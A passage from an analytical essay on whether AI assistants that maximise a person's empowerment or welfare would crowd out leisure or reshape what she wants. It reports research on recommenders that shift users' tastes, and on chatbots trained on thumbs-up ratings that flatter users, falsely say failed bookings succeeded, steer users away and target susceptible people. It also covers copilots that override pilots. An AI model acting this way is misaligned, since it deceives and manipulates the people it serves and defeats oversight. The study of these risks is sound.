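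Cannell could reply that the long term begins early, since he says that experiments with simple approximations of empowerment show plans converging over periods far shorter than a human life. But those experiments mostly involve mazes, games and simulated bodies. Although they show that gaining control is useful in such settings, they don't show that different people's best plans agree after two years or fifteen. The mixture therefore protects Ana's immediate pleasures from being crowded out better than it protects her lifelong projects. It also gives the AI some reason to reshape her wherever the two parts disagree, and it has no separate provision for recovery.

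An AI with a faulty model of a person's short-term values would need correction, but Cannell says only that corrigibility may or may not be useful for mixed designs. Harms would object to adding corrigibility as a third aim, because the other two could give the AI reasons to resist correction.

Heitzig and Potham mention another way of combining the aims, which avoids a boundary in time. The assistant would help Ana with what she wants now, and would keep long-term power above a minimum instead of maximising it. In one version, it could not take actions expected to leave people with less power in the long run than they have today. As long as Ana's power stayed safely above the minimum, the assistant would gain nothing by making her thriftier.

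A strict limit would still forbid the trip to Lisbon if it used up power that nothing else replaced. A lower limit, such as enough savings to live on for a year, would leave most of her choices to her. But the part of the assistant that helped her get what she wanted would still have a reason to make her wants easier to satisfy, and she could give up the quartet without coming near the limit.

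## Whether leisure and other poorly measured goods are crowded out

An assistant that plans Ana's week can give more time to one activity only by taking it from another. If leisure adds little to the assistant's score, the assistant will leave little time for it, and Ana could lose her cello evenings while wanting them as much as ever.

### Forty free hours

Suppose Ana has 40 free hours a week to divide between study, s, and leisure, l, and the true value of her week is

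√s + √l

The square roots mean that each extra hour of either activity is worth a little less than the hour before. Her best week has 20 hours of each, with a value of about 8.94. The assistant, however, maximises a proxy that multiplies the value of leisure by a weight, w:

√s + w√l

The AI moves hours from leisure to study until the last hour of each adds the same amount to the proxy. This happens when l/s, the ratio of leisure to study hours, equals w², the square of leisure's weight in the proxy, so leisure time shrinks faster than the weight.

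| Weight on leisure | Leisure time | True value of the week | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 8.94 | none |
| 0.5 | 8 hours | 8.49 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 24 minutes | 6.92 | 23% |
| 0 | none | 6.32 | 29% |

If leisure is given half its proper weight, Ana loses most of her leisure but only a twentieth of the value of her week, because she also values the extra study. At a tenth of its proper weight, leisure almost disappears. These figures assume that value grows with the square root of the hours. If it grew with the logarithm instead, a weight of a tenth would leave her about 3.6 hours of leisure.

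Saving Ana time would not solve the problem. If the assistant took over ten hours of housework a week, she would want five of those hours for leisure, but with w at 0.1 the assistant would give her only about six more minutes. How workers use the time AI saves them at the office is only weak evidence here, because an employer usually has a claim on those hours, while Ana controls her own evenings until she hands over her calendar.

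Maximising a welfare proxy can also crowd things out, though probably different things. An assistant that maximised Ana's mood ratings might leave her time for the cello but cut her visits to a friend in hospital, which she values even though they make her sad.

### A theorem about what the score omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a general version of the problem. They describe the world by a list of attributes a person cares about, which for Ana might include savings, health, friendships and free time. More of any attribute is always better for her, but a shared limit on resources forces trade-offs. Each attribute has a minimum. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

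They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and score higher.

A second theorem shows that a robot with any incomplete proxy will eventually push the person below any given level of value, however low, if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad for her, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

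When the proxy gives leisure no weight, Ana loses all of it, as the first theorem implies. The second theorem does not apply to her week, because leisure can't fall below zero hours, and at zero she still has 71 per cent of the best possible value. Debt and illness can get much worse than that, so leaving them out of the proxy could harm her far more than leaving out leisure. Neither theorem covers a proxy that includes everything but gets the weights wrong, which is why a weight of a tenth still leaves her 24 minutes of leisure.

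The harm may also come late. In an example about a recommender system, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give equal value to advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. Optimising for revenue and engagement raises the total value at first and then lowers it, and optimising for any other pair eventually does harm too. If Ana starts with 5 hours of study and 35 of leisure, each hour that the assistant moves to study improves her week until she has 20 of each. She is worse off than at the start only once she studies for more than 35 hours. A trial period could easily end before then, while Ana is still delighted with the assistant.

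Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two remedies work under further assumptions. One is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Ana would keep the leisure she has now, and the assistant could still take over housework or help her learn more in each hour of study. But the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is difficult.

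Alternatively, the person could replace the proxy often. At each review she would choose the attributes that matter most to her relative to the resources they use. With 5 hours of study Ana would ask for more study, and with 30 she would ask for more leisure. Each round makes her better off if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between reviews. If the robot could be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of something the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, found a precedent for regular reviews in economics, where people who can't foresee everything sometimes deliberately write an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it when they know more.

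### Teachers, builders and bonuses

Economists had already studied this problem in how employers pay people. Supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what the test covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out conditions under which the opponents are right. In their main model, a worker finds effort equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest.

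One of their results concerns a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose that work done without any such care is worthless to the owner, and that the builder is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. The best contract is then a fixed wage. Even a small bonus for speed would make him put all his effort into speed. With no bonus, he doesn't mind how he divides those hours between speed and care, so he will divide them as the owner asks.

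Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a study by Anderson and Schmittlein of how electronics firms chose between employed salespeople and independent agents, who usually depend more on commission. The best predictor of employing salespeople was how hard managers found it to measure each person's sales. This fits the theory, though the study compared firms and was not an experiment.

A score that covers only part of Ana's life may therefore be worse for her than no score. Developers could leave her free time out of the assistant's objective and have it follow her instructions there. The analogy is weakest here, because the builder starts out willing to work and take direction, whereas developers have to train that willingness into an AI.

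Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that restrictions can replace incentives when results are hard to measure. Ana could forbid the assistant to schedule anything in 15 hours of her week. She would then study for 25 hours and lose less than 1 per cent of the true value, even though 15 hours is not the best choice and nobody has measured what leisure is worth to her. Such a rule protects her time but not how she uses it. However, it is easy to set up and hard to misunderstand.

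### Whether fun is useful enough to keep

Cannell doubts that an empowering AI would take away much fun, because he thinks most fun is useful. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he attributes the appeal of video games to the strong feeling of empowerment they give. If the AI did change people, he expects it would keep fun or "give us some improved version of it".

Byrnes replied that Cannell's claim about fun could mean two things. People might be born wanting power and learn that fun helps them get it. Or they might be born wanting fun, because having fun tended to give their ancestors power and therefore more descendants. Byrnes accepted the second account but firmly rejected the first, since children and animals play long before they could know that play is useful. He argued that people therefore want fun as an end in itself.

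Cannell agreed that the second account was mostly right, though he thought people learn the use of some things, such as money, quite quickly. The two therefore largely agree about human psychology, but still disagree about whether an AI that can pursue power directly would preserve the wants that evolved as a rough guide to power.

The best reason to doubt it is Steiner's point that a search for the most compressible data would not produce music. He argues that people first want good things for other reasons and only then notice that those things bring more power than their opposites. Playing the cello may well leave Ana with more power than an evening of boredom would, but the assistant also compares it with all her other options, including an accounting course, which might give her more power still.

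The assistant would still leave Ana some leisure if rest made her study more effective. Suppose its score is √s × l/(l + 2). With no leisure she learns nothing, with 2 hours she learns half as much per week as a fully rested person studying for the same time, and with 10 hours she learns five-sixths as much. The score is highest with 30 hours of study and 10 of leisure, which is far better for her than 24 minutes of leisure. But if she also valued leisure for itself, adding √l to the same formula, she would choose about 24 hours of it. The assistant would also prefer whatever form of leisure restored her best, so it might replace the cello with a nap.

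Cannell expects that a very capable AI would do most of the hard work itself, which is more reassuring. If Ana's studying hardly affected her power, the assistant would gain little by making her study. In the forty-hour example, if the weight on study also fell to a tenth, the assistant would give her back all 20 hours of leisure. More capable AI could therefore reduce crowding out, as long as leisure has some weight in the score. If leisure has none, the assistant would fill all 40 hours with study even if study had only a tiny weight.

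He also argues that digital people competing for resources would face pressure to favour power even without such an AI. That may be a reasonable forecast, but it is a poor defence of the objective, because a person might want an assistant partly for protection from that kind of pressure.

### Overtime is not a hobby

Cannell would have the AI learn people's short-term pleasures separately, which should give Ana's evenings some weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how such learning can go wrong. If Ana works overtime to pay for a summer in Lisbon, an assistant that learns from her choices may conclude that she enjoys overtime. Common methods assume that people choose what is rewarding in itself, but people also choose things for what they lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on choices between single steps,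 a standard method can mistake the whole long-run value of a situation for its immediate reward.

They also prove that in one small example even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst possible outcome. In a version with invented numbers, ordinary weeks are worth 0 to Ana, and about 100 of them pass before she gets a chance to prepare for something wonderful. A week of preparation is worth −1 to her, the event is worth 100, and then the ordinary weeks begin again. She averages about 0.97 a week over the whole cycle.

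Now suppose the assistant mistakenly assigns a reward of 5 to each week of preparation. By its measure, preparing forever scores 5 a week and going through the cycle scores about 1.03. It therefore keeps her preparing, although each week is really worth −1 to her, and the event never comes. A small error in what the assistant has learned thus leads to the problem Byrnes complains about, gathering power and never using it.

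The example depends on the good thing being rare and the preparation being easy to repeat. A summer in Lisbon fits better than a weekly cello evening, which Ana can return to within days. The proof covers only this example, although Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in more complicated settings with the same two features.

### When people can see the count

Measuring a leisure activity can make it less enjoyable without reducing the time spent on it. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Etkin (2016) ran six experiments in which some people could see a running count of what they had done. In one, 105 students coloured shapes for ten minutes. Those with a counter on the screen coloured more shapes on average (8.7 versus 6.9) but rated their enjoyment lower (4.6 versus 5.1 out of 7), and independent judges found their drawings less creative.

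Counting people's steps can make them enjoy walking less, even when they choose to be counted. In a study of 95 students, Etkin offered some of them a pedometer for the day, and all but four accepted. They walked more than a comparison group whose pedometers she had taped shut, but rated their enjoyment of walking at 4.8, compared with 5.3 for the other group. People don't seem to expect this. When Etkin asked 104 others, 88 per cent wanted their steps counted, and on average they predicted that it would make walking more enjoyable.

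Her explanation is that counting makes an activity feel like work. She tested this by having 310 students read part of a book for eight minutes. A page count lowered enjoyment from 6.0 to 5.2 among students who were told nothing about the purpose of reading, but made no significant difference among those told that reading is useful and educational.

The effect could continue after the page count was removed. In an experiment with 236 adults, Etkin removed the count for the last two minutes, and people who had seen it then read 3.8 pages, compared with 4.2 for those who had not. In the smallest experiment, 9 of the 33 people with access to a count chose to keep reading, compared with 16 of the 33 without one, but this difference is too small to prove much by itself.

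All six experiments found lower enjoyment with a count, which is fairly good evidence of a short-term effect. But in two of them the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and no session lasted longer than a day. Counting may increase enjoyment for people who have a target. When Etkin asked readers to get through as many pages as possible, those with a count enjoyed reading slightly more, although this result was also borderline. If Ana were preparing for an audition, she might welcome a practice log.

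The experiments involved no AI, and the effect seems to depend on people paying attention to the number. The results are a reason not to show Ana a weekly leisure score, but they provide no evidence about a score she never sees. She could still lose her Tuesdays because of a hidden score.

### When the number becomes the aim

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more lasting effect in *Value Capture* (2024). Value capture happens when someone with rich or still-developing values meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own life. Nguyen tells of two friends on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily step goals.

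The main case study is the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's research on the *US News and World Report* law school rankings. Some schools had concentrated on serving local communities, which the ranking formula did not count. They fell in the rankings, lost donations and applicants, and in most cases gave up those missions. Their administrators may have cared about the missions as much as before, so the case closely resembles crowding out in the forty-hour example.

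Students seem to have changed more deeply. Before the rankings appeared, many visited schools and thought about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most seemed to care about the rank itself. Some of this was prudent, because employers look at rankings too. But prudence does not explain another of Nguyen's cases, in which governments became eager to climb the United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life, although no reward depended on their position.

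These cases show that a number can displace what it was supposed to represent, even when no AI is optimising it. They can't show how often a personal assistant would have this effect, because a public ranking also involves rivals and an audience. Using a number also doesn't always amount to capture. For example, someone can count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel healthier, and stop if they don't.

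Nguyen also describes a kind of capture that is harder to notice, in which people still describe their values in the old words but judge particular choices by the metric. Ana might still say she plays for pleasure, yet consider an evening wasted because her log records only 20 minutes of practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's regular reviews would then protect her little, because they rely on her noticing what the proxy leaves out, and she would be judging her week by the proxy.

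## What built and deployed systems have done

The arguments about reshaping describe what a very good optimiser would do. A real system may never find the plans that raise its score most, or people may be hard to change. A direct test would give real people an assistant with one of these objectives for several months, leave it free to affect what they want, and compare how their wants change with how wants change in a group without the assistant. Existing experiments each do part of this. Those on empowerment hold the person's wants fixed, those in which wants can change use simulated people, and those with real people do not track their wants over time.

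### Helpers for simulated people

Simulations support the practical case for empowerment, which is that it works when an AI misreads what someone wants. Du and colleagues put a simulated person in a grid, with a block on each side that only an AI could move. When the AI inferred the person's goal from a list of two possibilities, one of them correct, the person always reached the goal, in about 2.6 steps on average. When the list left out the true goal, the person reached it only 55 per cent of the time, because the AI sometimes pushed a block onto it. An AI that maximised the person's empowerment without knowing the goal always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

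Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. In one grid, the leader's goal was an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper had no information about the apple. When its look-ahead was long enough and later steps had enough weight, it went to the switch and stayed there.

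In a second grid, the apple lay in a dead end and the leader could get it without help. A far-sighted helper kept out of the way. A helper that looked only a short way ahead, but still gave weight to later steps, stood in the entrance and kept the leader from the apple, the only thing it wanted. This preserved the leader's options, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go next.

Franzmeyer and his colleagues recommend a longer horizon, which solved the problem in this grid, probably because their longest setting covered 12 steps, enough for the leader to walk back out. A longer horizon would not help if the loss of options were permanent, as it is when Ana uses her ticket. It also did not fix Du and colleagues' method, which Franzmeyer's team tried on the same grids. With a horizon of 1 step, the helper using that method left the door shut. With 3 steps it opened the door but blocked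 the dead end, and with 12 it left the door shut and blocked the dead end. Franzmeyer's team suspects that the method was partly counting the helper's own options.

For two larger games they used a simpler score, the uncertainty in the leader's next move. In a game of tag, three helpers given this score protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers given the leader's own reward. Like effective empowerment, this score depends on how the leader behaves, so a helper could in principle raise it by making the leader less decided. But the researchers had fixed how the leader chose its moves before they trained the helpers, so the helpers could change only the situations it faced.

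The same limit applies to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which tests effective empowerment in the cooking game *Overcooked*. A program trained by imitation played the cook, and the AI passed it ingredients and dishes. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored about 91, compared with 69 when the AI acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's reward. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the AI waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot might have produced a soup sooner, but adding to the cook's pot gave the cook's action more effect.

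That is attractive behaviour in an assistant, but the cook's aim never changed, so the experiment could not show whether the AI would have preferred a cook with different aims. The paper also warns that maximising empowerment may conflict with goals that narrow a person's options. Its example is a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday.

### Other people in the room

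An assistant that gives one person more options may take them from others, as when a manager's assistant keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in small grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and counted how many left the bystander with less influence over its own future than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

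| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses if the assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander loses if the assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, ended up occupying the bystander's goal. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user.

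The two objectives did about equally badly with the weaker assistants, but empowerment did much better with the stronger ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowering assistant had less reason to do so because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Empowerment's advantage therefore comes partly from a modelling choice. The percentages also depend on the layouts, which all began with boxes around the user, so they do not estimate how often bystanders would lose out in a home or office.

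The researchers then tested a remedy, an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 further layouts, and in 106 of these an assistant working for the user alone had disempowered the bystander. Under the joint objective, the bystander gained influence in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts, with no significant change in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals, and the bystander reached more. Somebody has to decide how much of Ana's success to give up for her neighbours, and equal weighting is only one option.

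None of this tests whether an assistant would change what a person wants, because the user and the bystander both followed fixed route-planning rules, and each was given a new goal at random after reaching the last one. The bystander lost out because the assistant's score didn't include its options, and Ana's leisure might lose out for the same reason.

### Pilots and programmers

Du and colleagues also tested their method on 20 volunteers playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's commands. It earned reward for landing between the flags but had no information about where they were. One version also earned a small bonus that grew with the spread of positions the craft could reach under random commands. The researchers used this spread as a cruder stand-in for empowerment.

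People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the empowerment bonus and 17 per cent without it. They agreed more strongly that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier. On a scale from 1 to 7 for which copilot they preferred, the most common answer was the strongest possible preference for the empowering one, but the average was only 4.9. Their comments suggest that it steadied the craft but left them less control over sideways movement.

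Increasing the bonus made the copilot focus more on keeping the craft stable, and when the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. In the discussion of Cannell's essay, Stephen Zhao read this as evidence that empowerment is not safe to maximise, because the pilot wants to land but the copilot prevents it, since landing reduces the pilot's options. Cannell replied that most machine-learning systems fail when their settings are wrong, and that the game is too short to test his claim. He argued that if fuel were limited, a crash were fatal and the pilot had years of work to do on the ground, the most empowering plan would be to land safely.

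Cannell is right that the game gives the pilot nothing to do after landing, which makes it a poor test of a claim about long horizons. But in his version the copilot lands because the ground offers more options than the air, so it would still hover if the pilot wanted to land somewhere that left little to do afterwards. The dead end in Franzmeyer's grid is such a place. Zhao's point about the size of the bonus also still holds. Du and colleagues chose the bonus's weight by trying many values with simulated pilots and counting successful landings, so they relied on knowing what pilots want. Ana's developers would have no similar count of successes in her life to use in choosing a weight.

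*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, reports the most recent test with real people. Researchers trained a language model as a coding assistant, using examples of text that people had written. The assistant learned to fill in the parts it could confidently predict anyone would write, then stop and leave the next real decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time and accepted its suggestions at a 31 per cent higher rate.

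This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can help people and still leave decisions to them. It has little bearing on the dispute between Cannell and Byrnes, because finishing the predictable part of a program is very different from planning how much power someone will have in ten years. An assistant that stops at each decision also has few chances to influence what the person chooses. Neither the pilots nor the programmers reported whether their aims had changed. The researchers asked which assistant they liked, but people might like an assistant even if it had changed what they wanted.

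The experiments offer some support for Byrnes's complaint about cashing in. Two systems built by different groups, a copilot and a grid-world helper, each kept a person from reaching a goal because reaching it would have reduced that person's options. Neither system was able to take the further step of making the person stop wanting the goal.

### Recommenders that move people's tastes

Systems that learn from clicks and ratings are closer to a welfare-maximising assistant, since both signals are crude measures of satisfaction. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes could change, and the researchers knew exactly what those tastes were.

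The researchers modelled each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and users value an item more the closer it lies to that direction. Tastes drift because people find it convenient to like what they expect to be offered, an idea taken from economics. The researchers also made users near two points on the circle more consistent in their choices. A recommender could get more engagement from those users, so it stood to gain by moving others towards those points.

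The researchers trained one recommender to consider only the next choice and another to maximise engagement over a series of choices. They then judged the items users picked against the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
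|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender moved users towards a single region of the circle. It scored highest when judged by the tastes it had helped to create, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value by users' original tastes. The theory of influence incentives predicts this pattern, and an ordinary training method produced it without being designed to. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far.

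The penalty in the last row, which rewards the recommender for items that users would also have valued by the other two standards, largely worked. Engagement was about 30 per cent lower than with the unpenalised system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree. The researchers also showed that a developer could estimate preference shifts before releasing a system. A model trained only on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly.

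The simulation is limited because the researchers deliberately chose a setting that rewarded manipulation. It shows that training can discover an incentive to influence people where one exists, but not that a real platform has one. Outsiders would struggle to check, because platforms give no external access to the models that rank their content (*Agentic AI*, 2026). YouTube's engineers described in 2016 how they trained their system on what people watched, but researchers still disagree about whether watch time reflects satisfaction or favours videos that hold people's attention and seem worthless afterwards.

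Kanwal and Tran have since proposed replacing the penalty with a cap on how far, and how quickly, a system may move someone's preferences away from the course they would have taken under a baseline policy. Unlike a penalty, a cap would forbid a large shift however much engagement it brought. Both approaches still need a baseline, and random recommendations are an odd way to represent how someone's tastes would develop if left alone.

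### Chatbots trained for a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same problem in conversation. They started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played its users and rated each conversation positive or negative. The researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on these ratings, collecting new conversations each round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

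Much of the chatbot's behaviour was flattery. It encouraged users who wanted to abuse drugs or steal, and it agreed with political views however extreme they were. This is bad for people, but the chatbot was mostly endorsing wants and opinions they already had. An AI doesn't need to change these if it can get approval by agreeing with them.

In two other settings, the chatbot came closer to changing what users wanted. In one, users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In the other, a user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the user should go, for instance because of the weather in New York.

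The remark about the weather is a small example of what the theory predicts for Ana's string quartet, where an AI that can't satisfy a want can gain by weakening it. This behaviour was also hard to remove. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations before each round of retraining, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them. Talking someone out of a trip can look like considerate advice, and the filter often let it through.

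The chatbot also learned which users to target. In one version of the drug and theft conversations, only 2 per cent of users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The chatbot identified them from descriptions of their character and treated nearly everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference from the original model. Mixing in conventional safety training improved the test scores but had little effect on the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data.

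All the users were simulated, and some of the settings were artificial. The undecided users, for example, always enjoyed the harmful act once they had tried it, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They answer that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people give ratings of this kind, which is plausible. A more important limit for the question of whether AI changes what people want is that the chatbot learned from conversations of one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried up to ten, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The results are good evidence that training on approval can produce quick manipulation, but not that it can slowly change a person's tastes.

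When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But it does mean that developers could not rely on an assistant's own account of why it was encouraging Ana to give up the quartet.

An incentive to influence people also matters little if the AI is bad at it, and simulated users may be easier to sway than real ones. Where the chatbot changed users' choices, it may not have changed what they wanted. A user who was undecided about smoking and took it up because the chatbot left out the drawbacks may still care just as much about her health.

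### A week of ordinary conversations

People already use AI systems for personal decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during a week in December 2025. A language model rated the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them.

The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This is unrelated to empowerment measured in bits. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars once she has GPS, doesn't count in itself. Ana's unplayed cello would count only if she still valued playing it. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, the researchers mostly rated the potential for such harm, for instance when a user handed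 a moral judgment over to the AI.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. That would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

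Users usually invited this. They asked whether they were right, the AI emphatically said yes, and they built on its answer. In other conversations they asked for the exact words to send to a partner or relative and appeared to send them unchanged. Some regretted it at once and said the message did not sound like them. The researchers found signs of such unwanted actions in about one conversation in 5,600, and of users adopting a distorted belief in about one in 2,100.

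This looks more like delegation and flattery than like an AI pursuing a plan for its users. It matches the results for the chatbots trained on simulated ratings, which also did best by agreeing. Among the conversations that users in the study chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trained an assistant to earn more such ratings would therefore risk encouraging the pattern. In a separate test on invented prompts, even a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

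Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given the ratings simply because they sometimes want to defer to someone, as they do with doctors. The study also doesn't show that Claude's training caused the pattern. Moderate and severe cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the models or the people giving ratings had changed.

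The researchers found no confirmed case of a person adopting value judgments that were not her own, which is the category closest to a change in wants. They caution against taking much comfort from this, because their method could confirm a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Such a method is especially likely to miss a change in wants. If an assistant persuaded Ana over several months that she had never much cared about the quartet, each conversation might look like friendly advice, and she would have no regret to report.

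## Whether a later self could recover what was lost

If Ana lost interest in the cello without noticing, the loss might not be permanent. A defender of empowerment can argue that the assistant would make it easier for her to return to the cello, because the power she keeps now would still be available to her later.

She might be able to make up the lost playing time later. If she gives up two three-hour evenings a week for fifteen years, she loses 4,680 hours of playing. Suppose she works overtime instead, at her usual wage, and the money doubles on average before she uses it. It would then replace the pay from 9,360 hours of later work, so she could retire about five years early and have twice as many hours for the cello as she gave up. An assistant that looked after her health might also give her more years in which to play. Cannell expects people eventually to upload their minds, and if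 that let her live for centuries, fifteen years would be a short gap.

This argument is right for some things, such as a trip to Lisbon, which may be just as good at sixty and easier to afford. But the calculation includes only free hours, and Ana needs more than that to start playing again.

### Four conditions for a return

Suppose she stops at 35. She will play again at 60 only if what she gave up still exists, she has the means to take it up, she still has the ability or can regain it, and she still wants to. The probabilities below are invented. Each is the chance that a condition holds if the ones above it do, so multiplying them gives the chance that she plays again.

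| Condition at sixty | No assistant | Assistant that leaves her wants alone | Assistant that reshapes her wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are still people to play with | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| She has the time and money | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| She can still play, or can relearn | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| She still wants to | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **She plays again** | **19%** | **36%** | **5%** |

On these figures, the hopeful case is correct as long as the assistant leaves her wants alone. The assistant then nearly doubles her chance of playing again, mostly by making her richer. If it also reshapes her wants, she is much less likely to play again than she would have been without it. More money would then hardly help, because even if she were certain to have the means, her chance would rise only from 5.1 to 5.4 per cent. Raising the chance that she wants to play from 0.1 to 0.2 would double her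 chance of playing again.

An assistant that maximises her empowerment has a strong reason to secure her means to play. It has a weaker reason to preserve her ability to play, since that is one skill among many and an accounting course may give her more options. It has no general reason to preserve her wish to play.

Losing the wish to play is also harder to repair than losing the cello, the money or the technique. If Ana still wants to play, she can save up, take lessons and look for new people to play with, but without the wish she has no reason to begin. It might come back by chance, perhaps when she hears a neighbour practising. But an assistant that maximised her power would not try to revive it for the sake of the music, and might avoid doing so if playing would leave her less time for overtime.

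### What she could do and what she would do

Measures of reachable states do not capture this loss because they score Ana's situation, not her conduct. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say the maximum in the empowerment formula is a way to score the situation, "not a model of what the human will do". A sixty-year-old woman who will never touch her cello therefore gets the same score as one who longs to play hers.

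The same is true of Heitzig and Potham's measure, although it is based on goals. An 80 per cent chance of getting into an amateur orchestra if she tried would count in full, even if nothing could persuade her to try.

Measuring what she actually does wouldn't help much, because observing her evening gives no information if she is certain to play the cello or certain not to. She could go from loving the cello to ignoring it without changing that evening's score.

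There is a good reason to leave willingness out of the measure. If Ana gave up smoking, she could start again but wouldn't want to, and that shouldn't count as a loss of power. People also outgrow hobbies, friends and beliefs, and a score that included the chance of Ana returning to hers would give the assistant a reason to revive them. But a measure that ignores willingness can't distinguish an interest she outgrew from one the assistant talked her out of.

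### What money cannot buy back

Lisbon will probably still be there in twenty-five years, but some goods are available only for a limited time. If Ana has a daughter, the girl will have about 1,825 bedtimes before she turns five. Ana would miss 520 of them if she worked late twice a week, and she could not get them back at sixty.

Other goods take a long time to develop. Ana can make a new friend at sixty, but they won't have been friends for thirty years until she is ninety. A much longer life would give her time for such friendships, but it would not let her go back to her daughter's early childhood.

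An assistant could easily miss such goods even if they were on its list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that some goals, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee, depend on the path a person takes as well as where it ends. Being at home while a child is small is also such a goal. A measure can include it if each state of the world contains a record of what happened earlier. Without that record, two futures in which Ana is sixty, rich and has a grown-up daughter may score the same, even though she missed 520 bedtimes in one of them.

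With such a record, Heitzig and Potham's measure would count the goal as attained from then on if Ana had been there, but the goal would add nothing to her power in any later year if she had not. The assistant would therefore have some reason to help her get home in time. But as with the cello, one goal on a long list counts for very little, so a modest gain in savings could outweigh it.

### The wine that nobody opens

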